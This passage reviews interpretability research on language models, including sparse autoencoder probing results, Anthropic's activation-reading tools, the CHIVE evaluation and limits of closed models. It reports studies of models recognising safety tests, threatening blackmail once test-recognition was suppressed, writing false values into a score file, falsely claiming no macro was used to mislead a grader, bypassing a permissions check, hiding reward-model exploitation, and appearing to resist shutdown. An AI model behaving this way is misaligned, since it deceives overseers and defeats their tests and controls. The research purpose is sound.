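The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and kept 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 examples were "out of distribution", meaning they differed in kind from the training data. These came from other sources and used two jailbreaks left out of training. They also included unfamiliar decoys, which were requests that looked harmful but weren't, for instance because the user only wanted the text repeated in capital letters. All the activations came from one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which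 has about nine billion parameters.

The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Probe | Training examples | Similar new examples | Unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | Poor fit | Below the dense probe | Below the dense probe |
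| About 20 components | Good fit | Good | Worse than the dense probe |
| Dense linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | About 0.999 |

The probes built on components did worst on unfamiliar examples, where the researchers had expected them to do best. The size of the shortfall is a little unclear, because the post's summary calls the 20-component probes "distinctly worse" on these examples, while the detailed results describe the gap as mostly closed once a probe could use five or more components.

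Smith and colleagues worried that their test was unfair to the method, because they had trained the original chat autoencoders on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on real chat responses. The autoencoders might therefore have missed concepts specific to chat. Further training on chat data helped, but it closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new autoencoders from scratch on chat data did no better.

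Another experiment suggested that one cause was the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which had lost information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers trained a dense probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the chat-trained autoencoder.

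The autoencoders did help the team find faults in the data. One of the components that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before running the main comparison. They note that this slightly favoured the dense probe, which might otherwise have relied on the same clues and failed on unfamiliar prompts.

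The dense probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for a sparse autoencoder to do clearly better, but the researchers would have been content with a close result.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts might not give better sparse probes, because harmful intent may not depend on only a few concepts. In that case, the experiment would show a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect it to help. Nanda, who leads the team, replied that the probing result was only one of his reasons. Other attempts at practical tasks had also failed, researchers had found more flaws in the method, and the few successes seemed to him "pretty niche and contrived". He also argued that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so losing to a simple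 probe counts against the method whatever the cause. That seems right for anyone choosing a tool, but it doesn't address Marks's point about why the autoencoders lost.

The team decided to put less effort into fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the whole field had over-invested in them. It still expected them to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, where researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for.

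### The negative results from universities

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also made the task harder by using very few examples, lopsided classes, wrong labels, or test examples unlike the training ones.

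The researchers used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows" for three conditions: ordinary (plentiful and balanced) data, very few examples, and lopsided classes. It simulates a practitioner who tries several standard probing methods and picks whichever does best on validation data. They measured the chosen method's score on fresh test data, then added probes built on sparse autoencoders to the choices and measured again. Adding them brought no meaningful improvement on average across the datasets, and it slightly lowered the score with ordinary data. For the other two conditions, they compared one autoencoder probe directly with a standard one. The autoencoder probe did no better when labels were wrong, and it often did worse when the test examples were unlike the training ones.

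In one failure that was easy to trace, a component that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

An earlier Anthropic study, from October 2024, had found that probes on components slightly beat ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. One explanation Kantamneni and colleagues offer for the disagreement is that Anthropic used a single dataset, which might be one of the few that favour the method. They could not confirm this because Anthropic had published the result but outsiders had no access to the dataset.

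Their other explanation is that Anthropic's baseline was too weak. Anthropic had combined information from every word of the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same with autoencoder components, the share of datasets on which those probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way of combining information across words, the share fell to 8.7%.

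Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had nearly made the same mistake themselves. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. "This was discouraging because we really wanted SAEs to win!" they write. They had published a more favourable post a few months earlier. If they had stopped there, the public record would have contained another positive result, and no company would have been involved in that decision.

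This study was not fully independent of DeepMind. Three of its five authors were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Nanda was the senior author, and another author, Rajamanoharan, was joint lead author of the DeepMind post. The study also used autoencoders that DeepMind had released. The two projects should therefore not be counted as separate evidence from industry and academia. The overlap also means that DeepMind staff put their names to a negative result in a formal paper, which the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, accepted in 2025.

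*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Bristol, had no such tie. It examined the scores that researchers use to judge whether components are interpretable. To produce a score, a language model writes a description of what activates a component, and a language model then uses that description to predict which words in other passages activate it. If the predictions are accurate, the component counts as interpretable.

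Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of open-weight models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose learned parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the scores were similar for the trained and randomised models. But in trained models, the autoencoders' components from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in randomised models they mostly responded to one word or a few. The study therefore shows that a high average score is poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned, though it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

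Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023, and their scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer difference in their smallest models, and it narrowed as the models grew. Anthropic's check may have been sound for the model it used but told readers little about models of the size people use.

### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

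The DeepMind team had turned away from complete reverse-engineering by the end of 2025, partly because sparse autoencoders had disappointed it. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda that year, said that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead".

Under the new approach, researchers begin with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. They then choose a "proxy task" that they can measure on today's models and that would persuade them they had made progress. They try the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning or changing the prompt. The team still welcomes projects that start from curiosity, but aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm the insight.

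The essay gives an example from Anthropic, whose researchers wanted to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Subtracting the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts worked best, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. Nanda said in a talk that sparse autoencoders are "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

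Some readers disliked the new direction. One commenter on the essay argued that researchers can hardly ever predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The team partly concedes the point, and its members disagree about how much open-ended work to keep.

A commercial motive is also possible, since an employer may prefer research with visible uses. In the essay, the team asks whether it needs to prove itself useful to Google and answers that it has "a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact". Researchers still employed by Google could hardly have answered otherwise in public. But the team also names people outside the AI companies who had argued for much the same approach, and the probing results alone are reason enough for the change. If company priorities did play a part, they would have affected which questions the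 team studies from now on.

### Where the method stood in late 2026

Google DeepMind kept producing sparse autoencoders after losing confidence in them as a research programme. In December 2025 it released *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection for the Gemma 3 models, with demonstrations on the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

Negative results have continued to appear. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data generated from known concepts. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those concepts, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. On real models, the researchers compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had constrained part of the mechanism to random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the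 fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

The field's standard benchmark turned out to have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of its quality measures and found that two should no longer be used, partly because autoencoders could score worse on them with more training. He also trained four similar designs three times each, changing only the random starting point. On several measures, a different design won each round. A team that ran such a benchmark once and published because its design had won would often be reporting luck, even if every number was correct. The most reliable measure he tested was based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled for their negative result.

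Some published failures are easy to miss. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares methods for uncovering unusual behaviours that researchers have deliberately trained into models. It reports its sparse autoencoder results only in an appendix, because the autoencoders gave too noisy a signal on unrelated prompts. That experiment used one small Gemma 3 model, since ready-made autoencoders exist for only a few models. Google's decision about which autoencoders to release publicly therefore influenced which model the experiment could use.

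Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and reached a view close to DeepMind's. For a concept that researchers can already name, they recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe. They consider sparse autoencoders more attractive when researchers want a reusable vocabulary for exploring many questions. In one comparison they discuss, where the task was to make a model answer in a chosen language, a simple method scored 84.5 and its sparse-autoencoder counterpart scored 42.3. The two methods worked on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to differences in tasks, baselines and the information each method receives.

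### What DeepMind's decision to publish shows

The post is stronger evidence against blanket suppression because the team had a stake in the method. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and publicly released a large set of tools for using them, yet it reported under its own name that a simple probe did better. Google also had a modest commercial reason to keep quiet, since rivals that didn't know about the failure might have kept spending money on the method.

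In other respects, though, Google had little to lose by publishing. The experiment used an open-weight model and tested a general research technique that Google did not sell and that many readers associated with Anthropic. The post also made a useful recommendation, which was to monitor the most advanced models for unsafe behaviour with linear probes, since they take little compute. And Heap, Kantamneni and their colleagues had already released their own negative results, so DeepMind could not have protected the method's reputation for long by staying silent.

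The team posted the material on AI safety research forums instead of writing a paper, so anyone who estimated the rate of negative results by counting papers would have missed it. Even so, the post probably reached the relevant specialists faster than a conference paper would have. One forum's moderators promoted it to their selection of recommended posts, partly because it reported negative results. The published text contained an unfinished editing note, which suggests that nobody had polished it much. It is unknown whether the company also gave it a lighter review than it would have given a paper.

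Outsiders can check most of the work, since Gemma 2 and the original autoencoders are free to download. They can't repeat it exactly, because the unfamiliar examples included prompts from an internal Google chat dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues faced a greater limitation with Anthropic's classifier study, where the only dataset was private.

The post would probably have been allowed even under the restrictions the Financial Times described that spring, because it did not make Gemini look bad. An interpretability study that found something embarrassing in Gemini would be a more informative case.

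The closest example in the team's published work was reassuring. In a test where Gemini appeared to resist being shut down, the researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish its maths task and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The explanation is plausible and they tested it directly, but Google had no reason to object to it. Nanda mentioned a less settled case in his December 2025 talk. His team had been looking through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3, and he said there was "a lot of weird stuff in there" but did not say what it was.

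## Anthropic's studies of what happens inside Claude

In 2026 Anthropic published two new methods for reading Claude's activations, along with findings, some unflattering, about its own commercial models. One finding was that Claude showed signs of recognising safety tests without saying so. A third publication, by an overlapping group of researchers, then reported that tools of this kind did not help on a task where the right answers were known. Because Claude is a closed model, outsiders can test these claims only by using other models or studying what Claude writes.

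### Turning activations into sentences

Somebody has to interpret the components that a sparse autoencoder produces. A natural language autoencoder instead turns an activation into a short piece of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five snippets describing it. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to recover the original list of numbers. Training adjusts both copies to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. The researchers measure success like this:

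variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance of activations from their average)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The reconstructors for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the score kept rising. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which it had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" about at that point in a text. It also penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from that style. The finished explanations are readable but often wrong about details. One explanation of Claude's activations on a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. False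 claims about the text stayed about as common throughout training, so the researchers look for themes that recur at several points and try to confirm them by another method.

In the most useful case they describe, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The explanations kept mentioning the user's supposed native language well before the model wrote any of it. The team therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

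### Signs that Claude recognises a test

If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a safety test, the test reveals little about how it will behave in ordinary use. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test. To look for unwritten suspicions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random points in each response from Claude Opus 4.6, generated an explanation at each point, and had another model check whether the explanation referred to a test. They counted the transcript as "aware" if at least one of the 50 explanations did.

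Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, gives these results:

| Source of the transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions during coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

Claude never voiced a suspicion in the destructive-actions test. The real conversations came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

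The researchers could not observe what Claude "believed", so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they shifted Claude's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they shifted them away from it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

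The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would contain at least one mistake among their 50 explanations (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low figure for real conversations shows that errors can't be that common there, but benchmark questions look more like tests than ordinary chats do, so the error rate could be higher on them. The measure also misses cases. In a scenario that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, Claude openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the measure flagged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to use the figures to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often Claude believes it is in one.

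Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the explanations can be wrong about more than details. The reconstructor needs text that singles out an activation, and such text can still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine an explanation that lists words that set the state off, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then interprets the state as a decision by the model to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor needs only the list of words, the interpretation could be false without lowering the score. Similarly, a state that merely registered artificial wording or benchmark formatting would pass all of Anthropic's checks on test awareness.

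That seems right, but how much the difference matters depends on the use. If Anthropic wants to know whether a test is realistic enough, a model that has registered artificial wording is nearly as much of a problem as one that has concluded it is being tested, since either could behave differently as a result. The difference is essential to a claim like "Claude knew it was cheating". Šekrst and Geld add that Anthropic's advice to confirm explanations independently is easiest to follow for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden motives, which the tool was mainly built to find.

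### The auditing game and its conditions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations help an investigator, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Its training included documents about a made-up Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit 47 of those flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws.

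Anthropic reported that auditors with the new tool won between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without the tool won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. But the tool's users had some help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack, because the team had trained this autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where an earlier study had already located the relevant concept. The output of versions trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual quirks but not reward models.

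The scoring also involved judgement. The team added a clause to an existing rubric so that auditors could get credit for evidence from the model's internals, and tuned the automated grader until it agreed with two of the authors on 22 reports. These changes were reasonable, since the old rubric would have undercounted successes the tool makes possible, but they meant the people who built the tool also decided what counted as success. When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching worked well by itself and adding the tool didn't improve the results.

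Anthropic released its training code and ready-made autoencoders for several open-weight models, and outsiders soon found weaknesses in the autoencoders. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Anurin, who found that they largely summarise the model's input and rely heavily on invented quotations. It also describes a similar method that Chalnev developed independently. Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

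In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked with the open-weight models Qwen, Gemma and Apertus and proposed a different training signal to curb the growth of false claims. Anthropic had reported no such growth for Claude, so the two sets of results appear to differ. The models might differ, or the two teams might count false claims differently, but Lek and colleagues can't find out which without Claude's activations. In a later study, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that every ability they measured improved early in training, but that long training could then make some auditing abilities worse. Mossing also co-wrote Anthropic's original paper.

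### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's second method gives a list of words instead of sentences. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from how a small change in an activation at one layer would alter the model's final state, at the current word and at later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

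J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

J is a matrix, called a Jacobian, with one version for each layer. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's own output step:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here W is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final state into a score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and norm and softmax rescale the numbers. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate this general tendency from how the model uses the activation in one context.

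The words the lens shows often name a step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". Replacing "France" with "China" likewise changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), these patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers deleted the most active of them, Claude still wrote fluently and could extract facts from a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing.

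Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, the idea in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

The most awkward finding for the company came from a version of the blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in it, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns for such words and reran the scenario, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic called this concerning because the model's good behaviour might have depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic also described a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model edited a score file instead of improving the system that the scores measured. "Manipulation"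 appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values.

### What DeepMind's Neel Nanda reproduced

Anthropic asked Nanda to write a public review and sent him an advance draft. As he reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he and two scholars in the MATS research programme, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They used 25 prompts where Anthropic had used 1,000, since Anthropic's own tests had shown that small samples work nearly as well. The results were mixed:

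| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping patterns | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Similar, but less clean |
| Concepts shared across languages | Reproduced |
| Typing errors | Reproduced |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success because the data allowed only one right answer |
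| Multi-step recall of facts | Weak effect, and swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planning rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda sums this up as a replication of the paper's core claims and calls the paper "fantastic". That summary seems fair for the broad claim that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. But the Qwen results were weakest on multi-step recall, rhymes and arithmetic, and the Claude experiments on those tasks were among the evidence he found most persuasive. He suggests, plausibly, that his team may have made mistakes, that Qwen may be less capable, and that the facts it could recall may have been too easy. "France" and "Paris" may be close together inside the model, for example, so swapping one would partly swap the other.

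Results on Qwen therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim about Claude, but the successes do show that the method doesn't depend on one company's model or code.

Nanda also had doubts about the blackmail result. Switching off the pattern for a word like "fake" may just stop the model from writing that word, and a model that can't write down its suspicion may then reason differently. He still expected part of the effect to be real, because the original model had avoided blackmail even when it didn't voice a suspicion. Trying to separate the two explanations requires access to Claude's activations, which in practice only Anthropic has.

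The review was one of several that Anthropic commissioned and published together. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe discussing the paper with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic over several rounds in May and June 2026, while Anthropic was still revising it, partly in response to their questions. They objected, for instance, that the paper didn't show information entering the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as it does in the brain. Anthropic then added an analysis in which the model's later layers quickly settled on one reading of an ambiguous input. Dehaene and Naccache marked the passages about such additions, so readers can see what changed after their first draft.

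This is more open than most journal reviewing, which usually stays private. Its main drawback by comparison is that the company chose the reviewers, which a journal's editor would normally do. Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the theory that the paper applies to Claude, so they are expert judges of the comparison but perhaps also have an unusual stake in it. Nanda works for a competitor and had little reason to be kind, and Anthropic published his doubts on its website.

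Outsiders can also try the lens without an invitation. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, hosts a public version of it that shows how Qwen handles the spider question. *JLence* rebuilds the method from its description and runs it on an Apple computer, using Qwen and Gemma models with up to nine billion parameters.

### CHIVE: three tools against a reader of the transcript

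Many interpretability demonstrations don't establish what an investigator could have worked out from the transcript alone. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test that includes that comparison in *Would this change your answer?*. Their system, CHIVE, explains a model's behaviour by changing the prompt and seeing what happens.

In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short computer function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the error.

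CHIVE finds and investigates such cases automatically. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigating model then picks out unexpected behaviour and tests 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by no more than 15.

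An AI agent then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Other agents did the same but could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- a sparse autoencoder
- a natural language autoencoder
- an activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations

None of the tools helped on either Gemma 3 27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. With Gemma, the area under the curve, the measure DeepMind used for its probes, changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Changing the agent to a model from OpenAI or Google made no difference, and nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings to get more out of each tool.

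The agents did use the tools, and some outputs helped. In the randomNum case, the natural language autoencoder's output described the model as generating a number "between min and max", which pointed towards the cause. But other outputs were misleading or left out what mattered, and these cancelled the gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the transcript, but they almost never explained how the two were connected. Among the claims whose edits changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6%.

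Karvonen and colleagues note several limits to this finding. Anyone able to run the model could find the right answers by making the edits, so the task is only a stand-in for cases where no such check exists. The tools could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have been close to running the experiment. Some outcomes may have been impossible to predict by any method, and tools that trace a model's computation, rather than read its state at one point, might do better. The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games. The authors think this is because a planted motive shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt.

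In a post accompanying the paper, they add that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer traces in the activations. They still conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence".

This negative result was more damaging to Anthropic than DeepMind's paper on sparse autoencoders was to Google, because Anthropic had announced natural language autoencoders only three months earlier and was using such tools in its system cards. Three of CHIVE's four authors had worked on those autoencoders. They included Kantamneni, a lead author of the 113-dataset study of sparse autoencoders, and Samuel Marks, who had criticised DeepMind's probing test. The fourth, Karvonen, had led the work on activation oracles. So researchers at Anthropic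 could publish evidence against their own recent tools.

Anthropic introduced both reading methods with illustrated announcements for general readers, but published CHIVE less prominently, on its alignment research blog. Someone who follows only the announcements could easily know about the methods without knowing that they failed this test.

### What outsiders can repeat

The three publications differ a good deal in how far anyone outside Anthropic can check them.

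| | Outsiders can repeat | Outsiders can test only on another model | Outsiders must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoders | Readings from the versions released for open-weight models | Whether explanations improve with training, and how often they are false | Rates of test awareness in Claude, success in the auditing game, the faulty training data |
| Jacobian lens | Readings from open-weight models | Whether swapping a concept changes later reasoning | The swaps and deletions inside Claude, the blackmail result, the falsified scores |
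| CHIVE | The full comparison on Gemma and Qwen | No main result | No main result |

Karvonen and colleagues released their code, models and data, including the claims their quality filters had removed. A complete run to produce the test data cost them about $3,300 in Claude fees, which a university group could afford.

The tools therefore succeed in most of the findings that are hardest to check and fail in the one that is easiest to check. There is an innocent explanation, which is that a team can release everything only if it studies open-weight models, and Claude isn't one. But the CHIVE paper doesn't test the tools on Claude, where they might work better. Anthropic evaluated natural language autoencoders for three Claude models, and the version for the largest, Opus 4.6, did best on four of five measures, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the comparison is hard to interpret.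 Anthropic could settle whether the tools work better on Claude by running the CHIVE comparison on it and publishing the result, whatever it is.

Anyone who pays to use Claude can test some claims about its behaviour, though not about its activations. CHIVE's prompt edits need only ordinary access, so an outsider could take a puzzling response from a system card and test what in the prompt caused it. But outsiders can't always reproduce the behaviour. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones, because hidden instructions indicated a reward for even numbers. According to the paper's appendix, this "appears non-replicable on the public API", the service that outside developers use. Anthropic also finds many of a model's faults in early versions that outsiders can't query.

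### How a case gets into a system card

System cards contain some of the most consequential interpretability claims, since readers may use these claims to judge whether a model is safe. In the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability tools to investigate questions such as whether the model had recognised a test without saying so or was reasoning about how to please a grader. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

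The warnings don't tell a reader how the examples were found. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that flagged extreme cases among transcripts from training. This is a sensible way to look for trouble. It is a poor way to learn how reliable a tool is, because it favours transcripts in which the tool produced something striking. Suppose the tool wrongly reports an intention to conceal something in one transcript out of every 1,000. A search through 100,000 transcripts would then turn up about 100 false cases, and a few of them might look convincing beside a suspicious piece of behaviour. (The numbers are invented.)

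Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed each of their case studies by a second method, which strengthens the evidence for those cases. But readers can't work out a success rate from confirmed cases without knowing how many other leads the investigators followed and dropped. Karvonen and colleagues see an advantage in this kind of selection, since surprising outputs may carry more information than the average output in their test. Even if the selected cases are the most informative, they may still make the tool seem right more often than it is.

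They also write in their post that "most system card case studies do not include a transcript-reading reference", and that without one it is generally impossible to tell how much the tool added. In an example from the audit of Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, in a task. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its code. The natural language autoencoder described an attempt to mislead a grader, but a careful reader of the code would probably have suspected the same thing.

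A missing comparison matters even when a case study makes no explicit causal claim. One system card stated that a model had viewed its bypass of a permissions check as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. Saying that it would have stopped is a prediction about different circumstances, and CHIVE found no sign that the tools help with such predictions.

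The authors answer their own criticism by saying that the tools provide evidence about internal states "that no other method can obtain". Company researchers can make a similar case for their position, since nobody else can examine an unreleased model, its training data and its real conversations together. The tools do sometimes suggest explanations that experts miss. Nanda was impressed when the Jacobian lens indicated that Claude had taken some search results for a prompt injection, which hadn't occurred to him.

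An experiment in the appendix to the CHIVE paper suggests the tools are less necessary than they seem. Karvonen and colleagues described four puzzling behaviours from the natural language autoencoder paper to two older Claude models, leaving out the causes, and asked for five guesses at each cause. For every behaviour and both models, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people writing the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier, and a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right. When asked why a model had answered in Russian, though, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the faulty training data first in nine attempts out of ten. A search of Anthropic's training data settled that case, and no outsider could have made that search with any tool.

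## Which models outside researchers can study

Outside researchers who tested Anthropic's methods for reading activations had to use open-weight models instead of Claude, and most interpretability researchers are also limited to open-weight models. Companies influence what the field studies when they decide which models to release and on what terms, before anyone has a result to publish or withhold.

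### What a closed model hides

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with studying closed models. The paper uses "closed model" to mean the whole product, which takes in text, processes it in ways the company doesn't disclose, and returns text.

A company can change or withdraw a model that researchers have studied. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

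Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured how often research relies on models that companies later withdraw. They used a language model to identify every AI model used in 74,029 papers on language research from 2018 to 2026, and a manual check of 100 papers found it about 95% accurate. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 72% had used at least one version that the company had since marked for retirement, and 34% had used one that it had already shut down. Papers gave the exact version in only 14% of mentions, so later readers often can't tell which model produced a result. Dong and colleagues also cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models. None could be reproduced in full, for several reasons, including the withdrawal of models.

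A commercial AI product contains more than a language model. It may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and the company chooses the rule that turns the model's probabilities into words. If the product does arithmetic well, an outsider can't tell whether the model or a calculator produced the answers.

Outsiders studying a closed model can see the text it produces, but usually not the probabilities behind that text, let alone the model's activations. To test whether a model has some grasp of what is physically possible, for example, researchers could give it a sentence about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something else, then compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water". Both words are unlikely, so the model may never write either, and only the probabilities would reveal a difference. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed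 model that has offered full probabilities since two early ones, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1.

Their verdicts depend on what a researcher wants to find out:

| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Measure what a model does | Only if versions stay fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if versions stay fixed and the model can be separated from the product | Enough |
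| Explain behaviour from inputs and outputs | Only if all three problems are reduced | Enough |
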